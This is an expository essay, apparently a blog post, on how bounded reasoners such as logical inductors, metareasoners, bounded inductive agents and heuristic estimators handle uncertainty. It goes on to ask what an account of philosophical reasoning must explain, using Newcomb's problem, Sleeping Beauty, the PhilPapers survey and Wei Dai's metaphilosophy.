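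The thread's defenders propose to bound how many mistakes she makes instead of when she makes them, a standard kind of guarantee in learning theory. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm has such a bound, although the criterion does not require one. The algorithm numbers the traders, caps their losses, and pools them in a fund where trader number k, with a cap of b dollars, has weight 2^−(k+b). It sets prices so that the fund never gains more than $1. At these weights the other traders can lose at most $2 in total, so trader number k can never gain as much as 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars.

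For trader number 10 with a cap of $1, the bound is $6,144. If the trader earns ten cents from each error of a certain kind, the algorithm will make fewer than 61,440 such errors, though they may be spread over any number of days. For trader number 1,000, the bound has 302 digits. A trader that could reinvest its winnings would reach the bound after far fewer errors, but it often has to wait for a proof before collecting. The order of the traders therefore matters a lot. One defender would order them by program length, shortest first, so that the reasoner learns simple patterns early.

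The critic agrees that this might work well but draws the opposite conclusion. If the order matters so much, a good order would explain the success, and the criterion would explain very little. Suppose the algorithm stopped adding traders after some astronomically large number. Every general guarantee would fail, yet nobody would see a different output in their lifetime. A defender answers that each guarantee about a particular pattern and tolerance needs only one trader, and still holds if that trader is on the list. That is correct, but the defender has then conceded that the useful guarantees come from particular traders early in the list.

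Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and compare it with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from 1964. Solomonoff's ideal predictor uses every computable hypothesis about a sequence of observations, gives simpler ones more weight, and shifts the weight towards those that predict well. No computer can run it, but its basic recipe of consulting many experts, rewarding accuracy and penalising complexity is common in statistics and machine learning. Garrabrant and colleagues hope for a similar recipe for logic, except that a trader doesn't have to judge whether a sentence is true. It can profit just by trading on a difference in price between the sentence and its double negation.

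Before 2016, it was an open question whether a computable reasoner could be coherent in the limit, learn statistical patterns and trust its later beliefs without falling into paradox. The logical induction algorithm shows that this is possible, and one of its defenders in the thread calls it an existence proof. But it doesn't justify relying on the price of a sentence on day 1,000. Even a commenter who uses logical induction in their own research doubts that any practical algorithm will look much like it, because finding the fixed points that set the prices is too hard.

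### What a calculation is worth

Garrabrant and colleagues admit a second drawback, which is that their algorithm does not "think about what to think about". It prices whatever sentences its traders buy or sell, and it receives theorems in whatever order the deductive process lists them. It does not prioritize questions that someone needs answered by a deadline.

People who are short of time have to choose. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave the standard account of how in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), where metareasoning means reasoning about which reasoning to do. They treat a calculation as an action like any other, with costs and benefits:

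value of a calculation = expected value of acting after it − expected value of acting now − cost of the calculation.

A calculation has a benefit only if it might change what one does. Suppose the student from the first section will win a dollar if she says correctly whether 1,763 is prime. She thinks both answers are equally likely, so answering "prime" at once is worth 50 cents. Of the numbers not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, one in seven is divisible by 7. Dividing by 7 therefore has a one in seven chance of saving her from a wrong answer, which makes it worth about 14 cents. If 7 is not a factor, dividing by 11 is worth about 9 cents, then dividing by 13 about 8 cents, and then dividing by 17 about 6 cents.

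If each division takes time worth 7 cents to her, she should try 7, 11 and 13 and then stop. She will say "prime" and be wrong, because the smallest prime factor of 1,763 is 41, but stopping was reasonable given what she knew. If each division took only 1 cent's worth of time, she should do all ten.

The chances in the example were easy to get. Usually, working out the value of a calculation takes another calculation, and one could ask whether that one is worth doing, and so on without end. Russell and Wefald stop the regress with approximations, such as considering one step of calculation at a time, as if one had to act right after it. This can go wrong when neither half of a proof would change what one does, but the whole proof would.

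nostalgebraist (2017), in *nostalgebraist bayes a kinda sorta masterpost*, presses a related point against Bayesian accounts of reasoning in general. These start from a complete list of hypotheses with all the logical relations between them. Someone with a real decision to make doesn't have the list, and drawing it up takes effort, so whether to draw it up is itself a decision with costs. A commenter suggests starting from ignorance instead, by treating claims as independent until one notices a connection. nostalgebraist tried this on chains of claims in which each implies the next, as "California is a US state in 2100" implies "the US exists in 2100". With ten claims that each start at 70%, noticing the nine implications drives the last claim to 99.988%. No new fact about the world has come in, and hardly anyone would want to be so confident for that reason.

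nostalgebraist also says that the starting probabilities never described anyone's beliefs. A person who wrote down a probability for "California is a state and the US does not exist" would notice the implication while writing. Before she considers the combination she has no probability for it at all. nostalgebraist doubts that logical inductors solve this problem, and on the matter of choosing what to consider, they plainly don't.

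### Testing advice that promises more

An agent could also learn from experience which calculations are worth doing. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) define a kind of agent that could do this, although their theory covers all kinds of choices. Every day the agent faces a finite set of options, picks one and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never learns what reward the other options would have given. With each choice, it also estimates the reward it will get.

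The agent takes advice from a class of hypotheses, for example all those that a program can compute within a certain time. Each day a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. In effect the hypotheses bid for control of the agent, and the promises are their bids. A hypothesis *outpromises* the agent on a day when its promise is higher than the agent's own estimate. To test it, the agent follows its recommendation. The hypothesis's *record* is the sum, over the days on which the agent tested it, of the reward received minus the reward promised. Oesterheld and colleagues call the agent a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

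- It does not overestimate. For any margin ε > 0, its estimates exceed its rewards by less than ε on average from some day on.
- It covers every hypothesis in the class. Either the hypothesis outpromises it on only finitely many days, or the record of the hypothesis on its tests, looked at on the days when it outpromises the agent, falls without limit.

Under the second condition, the agent may continue to ignore a tempting promise only if it keeps collecting evidence that the promise is false.

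Suppose the agent chooses every day between 40 cents for certain and a ticket that pays a dollar if some remote binary digit of π is 1. The digits get more remote over time, and the agent can't compute anything that predicts them better than a coin toss. One hypothesis recommends the 40 cents and promises 0.40. The reward always equals the promise, so the hypothesis's record stays at 0 however often the agent tests it, and the agent can estimate less than 0.40 on only finitely many days. Another hypothesis recommends the ticket and promises 0.49. Tickets pay 0.50 on average, so its record improves with testing, and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least 0.49. The same goes for promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, so the estimates rise to at least 0.50 in the limit. Since the agent may not overestimate, it must also earn 0.50 on average, which requires taking the ticket on nearly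 all days.

If we add a hypothesis that recommends the 40 cents and promises 0.90, it will always outpromise the agent. The agent must therefore keep testing it forever, but the tests can become rare. If the agent tests it on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it makes 20 tests in the first million days. Each test lowers the hypothesis's record by 0.50, bringing it to −10, and the agent earns about $2 less in total than if it had taken the ticket on those days.

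The same reasoning resolves a choice that leads a logically omniscient agent into contradiction. One option pays 0.50. The other pays 1 if the agent's own program chooses the first option, and nothing otherwise. An omniscient agent would know which option it was about to choose, see that the other was better, and choose that instead, which contradicts what it knew. A boundedly rational inductive agent tries the second option now and then, gets nothing, and settles on the first with an estimate of 0.50. This works because the theory doesn't depend on what the unchosen option would have paid.

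This also helps with the agent from the previous section that never accepts a certain kind of successor because it wrongly expects disaster. If some hypothesis keeps recommending such successors and promising a high reward, a boundedly rational inductive agent has to try them. That is progress if the fear is mistaken, but the agent also tries them if the fear is correct, and the theory doesn't cover tests that the agent can't survive. Its agents are also myopic by design, pursuing the reward for the current decision regardless of the effect on later ones.

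This applies to thinking if the options are calculations. Every day the student gets a new number, and she can guess at once, try a few divisions, or check whether the number is one less than a square. Her reward is the prize minus the cost of her time. If the numbers are often one less than a square, a hypothesis that recommends checking for squares will earn the rewards it promises, and she will come to follow it. She never has to work out the value of a calculation in advance, so she avoids Russell and Wefald's regress. However, a calculation gets credit only for what it earns on the same day, so an afternoon spent proving a general fact about squares would look like a waste.

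The guarantees are again asymptotic. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could specify how an agent should best spend, for example, ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem, or at what odds it should bet on Goldbach's conjecture tonight. Their agent must eventually treat remote digits of π as fair coin tosses, but it needn't do so at first.

### Revising an estimate as arguments come in

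Logical inductors and bounded inductive agents both judge advice by its track record, but a mathematician who has just read an argument wants to know how it should change her estimate now. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu took up that question in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). They look for a "heuristic estimator", an algorithm that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. The arguments need not be proofs, and further arguments may overturn the guess.

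Much of this kind of reasoning relies on one default, which Christiano, Neyman and Xu call the presumption of independence. If we know the average of X and the average of Y but don't know how they are related, we estimate the average of their product by multiplying the two averages. This is a presumption because anyone can rebut it by pointing out how X and Y are related.

Suppose we want to know how many numbers n up to a million begin a pair of twin primes, meaning that n and n + 2 are both prime. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, so a random number in this range is prime with probability about 0.0785. If we presume that the primality of n is independent of the primality of n + 2, we expect 1,000,000 × 0.0785², or about 6,162, pairs. We can first correct this estimate for the fact that primes become rarer as numbers grow. The density of primes near n is about 1/ln n, and integrating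 its square from 2 to a million gives about 6,247 pairs.

The presumption also ignores the fact that n and n + 2 are either both odd or both even. If n is an odd prime, n + 2 is certain to be odd, but we had given this a chance of 1/2, so correcting for it doubles the estimate. Correcting for multiples of 3 lowers the estimate. A random number has a 2/3 chance of not being a multiple of 3. But a prime n larger than 3 leaves remainder 1 or 2 when divided by 3, about equally often, and if the remainder is 1, then n + 2 is a multiple of 3. The chance that n + 2 is not a multiple of 3 is therefore 1/2, so we multiply the estimate by (1/2) ÷ (2/3) = 3/4. For any odd prime p, the same argument gives a factor of p(p − 2)/(p − 1)², which is 15/16 for 5 and 35/36 for 7.

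| Argument supplied | Estimated pairs up to a million |
|---|---|
| Average density of primes, and independence | 6,162 |
| Primes thin out | 6,247 |
| n + 2 is odd whenever n is an odd prime | 12,494 |
| Connection through 3 | 9,370 |
| Connection through 5 | 8,785 |
| Connection through 7 | 8,541 |
| Connections through all larger primes | 8,248 |

The true count is 8,169, so the last estimate is off by less than 1%. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood published this way of estimating the number of twin primes in 1923. It implies that there are infinitely many twin primes, which nobody has proved. We have allowed for divisibility by every prime, but we still presume that nothing else connects n with n + 2.

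The estimates don't improve steadily. Before anyone mentioned the number 2, the estimate was too low by 1,922. Afterwards it was too high by 4,325, even though the argument was correct. Someone who supplied only arguments that raise the estimate would mislead the estimator even if every argument were correct, much as someone who chooses which proofs to show can mislead a Bayesian.

Nothing can keep an estimator from being wrong, but Christiano, Jacob Hilton, Andrea Lincoln, Neyman and Xu argue that it should not be able to *predict* its errors. Their 2024 paper, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, tries to make that precise. Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of a quantity Y given a set of arguments Π. At a minimum, the estimated error should be zero:

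G(Y − G(Y | Π) | Π) = 0.

If the estimator expected its own figure of 12,494 to be 3,000 too high, it should have given 9,494 in the first place. The paper argues for two stronger requirements. One, iterated estimation, compares a smaller set of arguments Π′ with a larger set Π that includes it:

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

When the estimator has been given only the argument about 2, its best guess at its estimate after also receiving the argument about 3 should be its present estimate, 12,494. This requirement is the counterpart of the theorem that a logical inductor expects no net change in its probabilities. The inductor satisfies that theorem only in the limit, while the estimator would have to meet its requirement exactly at every stage.

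The other requirement is error orthogonality: the estimator must estimate that its errors are uncorrelated with the estimates it gives. This rules out a pattern that can occur even when an estimator is right on average. Suppose that, over many counting problems, its high estimates tend to be too high and its low ones too low. It could then do better by moving every estimate towards the middle.

No known estimator does all of this. In 2022 Christiano, Neyman and Xu reported that no existing candidate satisfied even their basic coherence conditions. Their main open problem was whether any estimator can accept the intuitively good arguments from independence without also accepting spurious ones. The 2024 paper adds that it can be hard to tell whether a given estimator meets the two stronger requirements. It considers accuracy as a substitute, which roughly requires that errors average out to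 zero over a specified range of problems. Accuracy is easier to check, but the paper finds obstacles to achieving it in both estimation problems it studies.

In the later paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), Neyman considers whether the arguments that an estimator needs exist. The paper deals with reversible circuits, which map each string of 3n bits to a string of the same length, with no two strings giving the same output. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and in a random circuit each of them has about one chance in 1,024 that its output also ends in ten zeros. We should therefore expect about a thousand such cases. If a circuit had none, that would be an outrageous coincidence unless there were a reason for it. Neyman conjectures that a fast checking program could accept a short explanation for every circuit with no such cases, yet reject every purported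 explanation for at least 99% of random circuits.

Even if the conjecture is true, it implies only that a short explanation exists, and someone still has to find it. An estimator has the same limitation, because it uses the arguments it is given and does not determine which to look for next. When the estimate is 12,494 pairs, the most valuable next step is to consider divisibility by 3. The estimate does not indicate this, and iterated estimation requires the expected estimate after that step to equal the current one.

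## What an account of philosophical reasoning has to explain

Anyone who doubts an estimate of the number of twin primes up to a million can count them and see which arguments made the estimate more accurate. Philosophers seldom have such a check, so they mostly have to rely on further arguments to judge whether an argument has improved their views, and people can dispute those too. Metaphilosophy, the study of philosophical questions and methods, should explain how and when philosophers can judge arguments this way.

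A puzzle devised by the physicist William Newcomb shows the difficulty. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has set out two boxes, and you can take either the closed box or both. The clear box holds $1,000. The closed box holds $1 million if he predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if he predicted that you would take both. He made his prediction yesterday, and the contents of the boxes are now fixed. People who take only the closed box get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000. But whatever is in the closed box, taking both gets you $1,000 more than taking only the closed one.

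People who disagree about Newcomb's problem can agree that those who take one box get more money on average, and that the choice can't change what is already in the boxes. They disagree about which of these facts should guide the choice, and they can't settle that by doing more arithmetic.

### Questions without a method

Wei Dai, the computer engineer who introduced updateless decision theory, has been writing about the lack of a theory of philosophical reasoning since at least 2010. His *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) describes philosophy as what people do with questions that confuse them or that they have no established method for answering. He considers this confusion useful. For example, someone whose moral education dealt with promises and theft can notice, when a friend asks whether insects matter morally, that nothing she learned quite covers the case. She can then stop and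 think instead of confidently applying a familiar rule.

A commenter on the post suggests that ordinary Bayesian reasoning could explain this. A reasoner who has seen a coin land heads 1,000 times is nearly certain that it always will. When it lands tails, her probabilities spread out, and she feels confused, which prompts her to explore before she bets again. This may well describe some confusion, but she already had other hypotheses about the coin, whereas a person who meets Newcomb's problem for the first time may have no third rule of choice to move her probability to. nostalgebraist's complaint that Bayesian accounts start from a finished list of hypotheses applies to this account too.

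Dai also describes philosophy as a slow problem-solving method that may apply to any subject. One person can spend a lifetime on a philosophical question without gaining much confidence in an answer, so it makes sense to use philosophy to find faster methods. People used it to work out how science should proceed, rather than continuing to settle scientific questions one at a time with it. They also used it to develop logic for mathematics and decision theory for choices. Dai proposes doing the same for philosophy itself.

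Dai expects the slowness to be hard to avoid. In mathematics, a proof ends a debate, apart from a few rounds of finding and fixing mistakes. A proof may be hard to find, but it is comparatively easy to check. Dai suspects that no fixed number of rounds would settle every philosophical debate. Checking a philosophical argument means considering objections, replies to them, and objections to those replies, so it may be no easier than finding the argument.

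Dai compares this with a general Turing machine, a kind of computer described by Jürgen Schmidhuber that can revise its output. The machine solves a problem if it changes its answer only finitely many times and the last answer is right, even if it never halts. As with limit-computable probabilities, there is no signal that the answer is final. If philosophy works this way, a philosopher may already hold the right view of Newcomb's problem and be unable to tell. The comparison also assumes that philosophers eventually stop revising their views and end up with the right ones. The history of philosophy provides plenty of evidence that they revise their views, but much less that they settle on the right ones.

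Dai's most concrete proposal divides philosophical reasoning into three activities:

- proposing new ideas, arguments and objections;
- evaluating the ones already proposed;
- changing, in response to all of these, in ways that affect what one proposes and how one evaluates later.

The last of these is largely hidden. After a year of work on Newcomb's problem, a philosopher will notice things in a new puzzle that she would once have missed, and she may be unable to say what changed. Her papers record her arguments but not this change, so they would be little help to someone trying to copy her way of reasoning. As a shortcut, Dai considers copying only the evaluating and then searching for the arguments that score best, but he sees no reason to be confident that this would be safe. Heuristic estimators, which do only the evaluating, give his caution some support, because a one-sided selection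 of correct arguments can mislead them.

In the discussion below his post, Dai says he wants to understand what we are doing, or should be doing, when we do philosophy, at least as well as we now understand doing mathematics or science. A commenter doubts we could ever know that we had reached that understanding. The commenter would build a series of better and better models of philosophical reasoning, check them against human reasoning set aside for testing, and gain confidence if the models kept agreeing with that reasoning. Dai replies that the models might all fail on a class of problems that nobody has thought of yet and so nobody would know to test. That is a serious objection to relying on agreement, but it would also apply to the kind of theory Dai wants, unless there were some independent reason to think the theory covered everything.

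He considers the problem urgent because he thinks a powerful AI, or a civilisation of humans and AIs, would probably waste an astronomical amount of value if it acted on wrong philosophical ideas. In June 2026, Forethought, a research organisation, interviewed him about whether people must solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AIs with crucial questions about the long-run future, and whether AIs' philosophical competence is bound to lag behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog attributes most of the difficulty to the fact that people generally can't verify answers to philosophical questions.

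### Is philosophy an exception?

In June 2023 Dai wrote that we seem to understand how science works much better than how philosophy works, and that the two don't appear to use similar methods. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) contrasts this with the view of the Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson that philosophy is one science among others, though, like mathematics, not a natural science. On this view philosophy differs from other sciences no more than they differ from one another, and theoretical physics may be closer to philosophy than to experimental physics. Much like other sciences, philosophy advances through small contributions from thousands of people, some of them mediocre.

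Williamson usually takes a supposed difference between philosophy and the other sciences and argues that it misdescribes one or the other, or that it is minor. One such supposed difference is that philosophers study words or concepts while scientists study things. Williamson replies that a philosopher who asks what knowledge is wants to find out about knowledge, just as an ornithologist wants to find out about birds and not about the word "bird".

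Not all commenters on the post were persuaded. One finds it much harder to separate parthood (the relation between a part and its whole) from our concept of it than to separate birds from our concept of birds. Another points out that mathematicians can define a point and a line and then do geometry, while philosophers have to ask how people form categories, and must use categories to do so. A third thinks philosophy differs from other fields in how easily people get stuck on wrong answers, because contradictions are harder to notice than in mathematics and there is often no feedback from reality.

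Another commenter asks why, if philosophy is just a kind of science, we can't describe its method as precisely as we can describe that of science. We have formal logic and set theory for mathematics, and Solomonoff's theory of prediction for science. The commenter calls both accounts very far from perfect but knows of nothing even remotely like them for philosophy.

The contrast is real, but Solomonoff's theory covers less of science than the comparison suggests. His predictor receives observations one after another, doesn't choose which experiments to run, and starts with every hypothesis it will ever consider. A physicist who has to invent a new quantity to explain a puzzling result gets no more help from the theory than a philosopher does. If we compared philosophy with that part of science, the gap between how well we understand the two would look much smaller.

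Dai and Williamson could also both be right, since Williamson's claim is about methods and Dai's is about how well we understand them. Perhaps philosophers reason much as scientists do when they choose between theories, and neither group can say very precisely how. The post leans towards Dai, without much confidence.

Williamson (2024), in *Reflecting on One's Own Philosophical Practice*, asks how a philosopher's views about philosophy relate to the rest of her philosophy. According to *The Unexamined Philosophy Is Not Worth Doing*, he thinks that the study of philosophical method cannot and should not be philosophically neutral. If he is right, nobody can first establish the correct method on neutral ground and then apply it to the disputed questions. For instance, a theory of how to choose between decision theories will probably rely on assumptions that one side in Newcomb's problem rejects.

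### How philosophers argue

In *Is Philosophy Exceptional?*, Moti Mizrahi and Michael Dickinson searched 435,703 texts published between 1867 and 2014 in philosophy journals in the JSTOR archive. They wanted to know which of three kinds of argument philosophers use most. A deductive argument is meant to make its conclusion certain if the premises are true. An inductive argument is meant to make it probable, and an abductive argument supports a conclusion as the best explanation of something.

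To find them, they searched for pairs of expressions close together. One expression in each pair signals an argument, such as "therefore", "hence" or "it follows". The other signals the kind of argument: "necessarily" or "certainly" for deduction, "probably" or "likely" for induction, and "best explain" or "account for" for abduction. Nine signals of argument and four signals of each kind gave 36 pairs per kind. They ran each search three times, allowing up to three, six or ten words between the two expressions, and calculated a ratio for every year.

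| Average of the yearly ratios | Up to 3 words apart | Up to 6 | Up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive | 3.6% | 5.3% | 7.0% |
| Inductive | 3.0% | 4.5% | 6.0% |
| Abductive | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1.2% |

Deduction ranked first in all three searches, and the differences were statistically significant. Its lead over induction shrank by roughly 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points a decade, and in recent years inductive pairs were slightly more common than deductive ones. The averages give each year equal weight, so the few journals of the 1870s count as much as the many of the 2000s. "Mostly deductive" therefore describes the whole period better than it describes philosophy now.

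The method has weaknesses, several of which Mizrahi and Dickinson acknowledge. "Certainly" often expresses emphasis, and "likely" can occur in an abductive argument. Many deductive arguments contain no word like "necessarily", as in "All theorems have probability 1, and this is a theorem, so it has probability 1". The abductive phrases are also rarer in English than "probably", which may partly explain abduction's low score.

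Even a perfect count would not decide between Dai and Williamson. Mizrahi and Dickinson associate deduction with the view that philosophy is special, but mathematicians also argue deductively, and Williamson counts mathematics among the sciences. The corpus contains no chemistry or history journals for comparison. We also cannot infer where an argument's premises come from based on the kind of argument it is, a distinction Mizrahi and Dickinson draw themselves. For example, a philosopher can argue abductively from intuitions by presenting a theory as the best explanation of why people judge a certain case as they do.

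An earlier study that they describe addresses the source of the evidence more directly. In 2015 Joshua Knobe compared two samples of papers on the philosophy of mind. Of those published between 1960 and 1999, 62% used only a priori methods, which don't rely on observations or experiments, compared with 12% of those from 2009 to 2013. The change is large, though it concerns only one part of philosophy, which has a neighbouring science to draw on. It does show that philosophers can change their minds within a generation about what evidence a question needs. An account of philosophical reasoning should help us judge whether this change was an improvement, which we can't do by counting papers.

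### How far philosophers agree

Nearly 1,800 professional philosophers responded to the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which covered 100 questions. On Newcomb's problem, about 39% favoured taking both boxes and 31% taking one, while the rest gave other answers or none. About 52% accepted or leaned towards physicalism about the mind (the view that the mind is physical), and 32% rejected it or leaned against it. Agreement was much wider on some questions. For example, around 80% accepted that there is an external world and that we can know about it.

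In a 2015 publication on progress in philosophy, David Chalmers, one of the survey's organisers, used its first round, from 2009, to argue that philosophers haven't converged on the truth about the big questions. If they had, they would largely agree about them by now, and they don't. He contrasts this with mathematics, where many of the 23 open problems that David Hilbert listed in 1900 have since been solved. Chalmers does not deny that philosophy makes other kinds of progress, for example by clarifying questions and discovering which combinations of views are tenable.

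His explanation is that philosophical arguments rarely compel assent. A mathematician who dislikes a theorem can't reasonably reject a step in its proof, but a philosopher who dislikes a conclusion can usually reject a premise without giving up much. A new philosophical argument therefore tends to produce more sophisticated disagreement. In Newcomb's problem, for example, a two-boxer who hears about the average winnings replies that they reflect what the predictor put in the boxes, not the merits of the choice.

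Some of the lack of agreement may come from how we sort questions into subjects. Once people can answer a question reliably, they tend to stop calling it philosophy. Some commenters on Dai's 2019 post see philosophy as the parent of the sciences for this reason. One of them argues that philosophy is good at asking questions and breaking them into manageable pieces but bad at answering them, and gives truth tables as an exception. Before truth tables, whether Peirce's law holds could look like a matter for argument, but now a first-year student can settle it. A survey of current philosophical questions leaves out successes like this one, though it is hard to believe that enough questions have moved to other subjects to explain the lack of agreement on those that remain.

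Disagreement on this scale suggests that many philosophers are wrong, but not which ones. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai (2023) says that people do a lot of bad philosophy and often can't recognise good philosophy, and he points to the popularity of two-boxing among professionals. A two-boxer could make the same argument from the popularity of one-boxing. We can use these figures as evidence about philosophers' competence only if we already have a view about Newcomb's problem, and the method we used to reach that view is one of the methods in dispute.

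### Whether there is anything to get right

In a 2023 post, Dai describes how he became interested in philosophical reasoning. As a boy he liked science, which led him to the philosophy of science, then to probability theory, then to decision theory as a possible foundation for probability. Decision theory comes from philosophers trying to do philosophy, so he began to ask what doing philosophy consists of. At each step he found far fewer people who shared his interest. He wants to know how philosophical reasoning should ideally work, just as decision theory studies how people should make decisions rather than how they do.

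One respondent questions whether the ideal exists. People may be making things up based on their starting assumptions and surroundings, in which case there is no right way to do philosophy, just as there are no right preferences. The respondent concedes that computation could also have lacked a single right definition, but mathematicians found that very different definitions of "computable" pick out the same functions. Dai agrees that there may be no correct metaphilosophy and wishes more people would study the possibility.

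The same writer thinks that people reason badly over long chains of abstract argument unless they regularly get feedback from the world, and expects to learn more philosophy from building a company than from thinking in isolation. Dai asks which philosophical questions that would clarify and who has ever done it successfully. The reply is about practical decisions and the writer's own values. The advice is sensible for those, but building a company won't show whether insects have moral claims, and a one-boxer and a two-boxer can watch a thousand people play Newcomb's game without either learning anything they didn't already accept.

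A person can also mistake indecision for uncertainty. Suppose someone hesitates between the two rules of choice in Newcomb's problem and says she is 60% confident in one-boxing. If there is a fact about which rule is rational, the 60% is an ordinary probability, and further evidence could resolve her uncertainty. If there is no such fact, the 60% isn't a probability of anything, and she can resolve her hesitation only by deciding which rule to live by. The two cases may feel the same to her. An account that represents all hesitation as probability would therefore treat some questions as having answers when they have none.

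Another reply to Dai accepts norms for philosophy but rejects the search for foundations. It treats philosophy as one human practice among others, to which general norms already apply, so if lying is wrong in general, lying about philosophy is wrong too. This is circular, because we need philosophy to work out a theory of norms and a theory of norms to judge philosophy. The reply compares this to how programmers build compilers, the programs that turn source code into something a machine can run. They use an early version of a compiler to build the next, and early theories of norms and of philosophy can likewise help build later ones.

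The comparison shows that circularity need not stop anyone from starting. It doesn't show that the process produces good results, since a compiler with a hidden flaw can pass the flaw on to every version it builds. Programmers can at least test the result against a specification. Dai says he would take whatever he can get, with or without foundations, and asks how the idea would work in detail.

### Six things to explain

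These disputes don't settle what philosophy is, but they reveal six things that an account of philosophical reasoning should explain, whether or not philosophy is special.

1. **How questions arise and become precise.** Sally Haslanger, whose work Cath summarises, distinguishes three things that someone might mean by "What is knowledge?". The question might be about our concept of knowledge, about whatever real kind of thing our talk of knowledge tracks, or about the purpose that the concept serves. An answer to one may be no answer to the others. Something leads a philosopher to notice that a question has several readings and to judge that one of them deserves her time.

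2. **What counts as evidence, and for how much.** Tamar Gendler suggests that people can respond in conflicting ways to the same content when one thought experiment presents it abstractly and another concretely. Brian Weatherson argues that a theory may be true even if there are intuitive counterexamples to it. An account has to explain when an intuition about a case should count against a theory, and also what people should do when, as with the average winnings in Newcomb's problem, they dispute whether something is evidence at all.

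3. **How new concepts enter.** Newcomb's problem led philosophers to distinguish between choosing an act because it causes good results and choosing it because it is a sign of them. Someone who has never drawn the distinction has no opinion, not even a probability of one half, about which of the two should guide her. Reasoning that only redistributes confidence among existing claims leaves out how she comes to draw it.

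4. **How standards change.** Knobe's figures show philosophers of mind turning to evidence that their predecessors mostly did without. They had to judge the new standard by the standards they already had, or by something else that an account must name. Philosophers call one familiar proposal reflective equilibrium, in which general principles and particular judgments each give way to the other until they fit.

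5. **When disagreement shows that someone has made a mistake.** Two mathematicians who give different answers to a sum can't both be right. Two philosophers who differ over Newcomb's problem may have made a mistake, but they may also be answering different questions, or have settled on different rules where there was no fact to find. Each possibility calls for a different response, and a survey can't tell them apart.

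6. **When to stop.** If philosophy resembles a machine that may always revise its answer, the answer itself never signals that it is final. People still have to act, and no one can wait for the last objection. Russell and Wefald's rule for when to stop calculating requires some estimate of how much better one's view would become. Where people dispute what "better" means, they will dispute the estimate too.

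## Applying logical induction to philosophical questions

Logical induction deals with questions that a proof or calculation will eventually settle. The six tasks listed above arise mostly where no such proof is in prospect. A sceptic could argue that the theorems therefore give us no reason to trust a logical inductor with philosophy:

1. The theorems cover the sentences of a fixed formal language.
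2. Their guarantees of accuracy need truth values that deduction eventually supplies. For sentences that deduction leaves undecided, they secure only coherence and probabilities other than 0 and 1.
3. Many philosophical claims have no agreed formal statement, and no proof or observation settles them.
4. So the theorems do not show that a logical inductor would reason well about those claims.

A logical inductor might be an excellent philosopher, but we would need a reason beyond the theorems to expect it. Garrabrant and colleagues claim only that their criterion captures a portion of good reasoning about logical facts. Very little published work connects logical induction with metaphilosophy. The most direct link is Demski's model of two logical inductors, one of which represents human scientific and philosophical progress. If the sceptic is right, the theorems alone don't justify using a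 logical inductor to represent that progress.

### The Sleeping Beauty problem

One puzzle can test all three premises. On Sunday, experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, put her back to sleep with a drug that erases her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows the plan, but when she wakes she can't tell which day it is. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

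Adam Elga argued in 2000 that the answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem is one third, and David Lewis replied in 2001 that it is one half. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Wei Dai mentions similar puzzles about copying, forgetting and uncertainty about one's own place in the world, and says that nobody has fully solved them.

When Beauty wakes, there are three possibilities: Monday after heads, Monday after tails, and Tuesday after tails.

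- **One third.** The two tails wakings seem exactly alike to her, so they are equally probable. If someone told her that it was Monday, she should give heads one half, since the experimenters wake her on Monday either way and could even put off the toss until Monday night. Monday after heads is therefore as probable as Monday after tails. All three possibilities are equal, so each has probability 1/3.
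- **One half.** On Sunday she gave heads one half. She knew that she would wake at least once whatever happened, so waking teaches her nothing about the coin. Heads keeps its 1/2, and the two tails wakings get 1/4 each. If someone told her that it was Monday, her probability for heads would rise to (1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3.

Each side accepts that the other's answer follows from the other's assumptions. Both sides also agree about frequencies. In 1,000 runs of the experiment, the coin lands heads about 500 times, and about 500 of the roughly 1,500 wakings, or one third, follow heads.

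They can also agree about bets. Suppose someone offers Beauty a ticket at every waking that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. If the ticket costs p dollars, she gains 1 − p on a heads run and loses 2p on a tails run, so she breaks even when p is 1/3. If the seller offers only one ticket per run, she breaks even at 50 cents. A halfer (someone who answers one half) can pay 33 cents in the first game without giving up her view, because she buys two losing tickets on a tails run.

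Accuracy does not decide the matter either, because the most accurate probability depends on how we count errors. Suppose we measure Beauty's error by the squared distance between her probability of heads, x, and the truth. If we add up the errors over all wakings, heads contributes (1 − x)² and tails contributes 2x², and the sum is smallest at x = 1/3. If we count each run once, the sum is (1 − x)² + x², which is smallest at x = 1/2.

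The dispute is about two principles. One is that Beauty should give heads probability 1/2 when she learns that it is Monday. The other is that waking gives her no evidence about the coin, so she should still give heads 1/2 when she wakes. She can't follow both if she revises her beliefs in the ordinary way, because heads would have probability 1/2 and Monday after tails would need the same, leaving none for Tuesday. Thirders reject the principle about waking, and Lewis rejected the one about Monday. A third group keeps both principles and rejects the ordinary rule of revision for beliefs about what day it is. All three groups can check this derivation and find it correct, yet still disagree about which rule to give up.

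### How much of philosophy is logic

Thane Ruthenis would agree with much of the third premise. In *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, Ruthenis says that philosophy still lacks robust formal or even semi-formal definitions of what it does, and proposes some, hoping they would let people tell whether an attempt at philosophy had succeeded.

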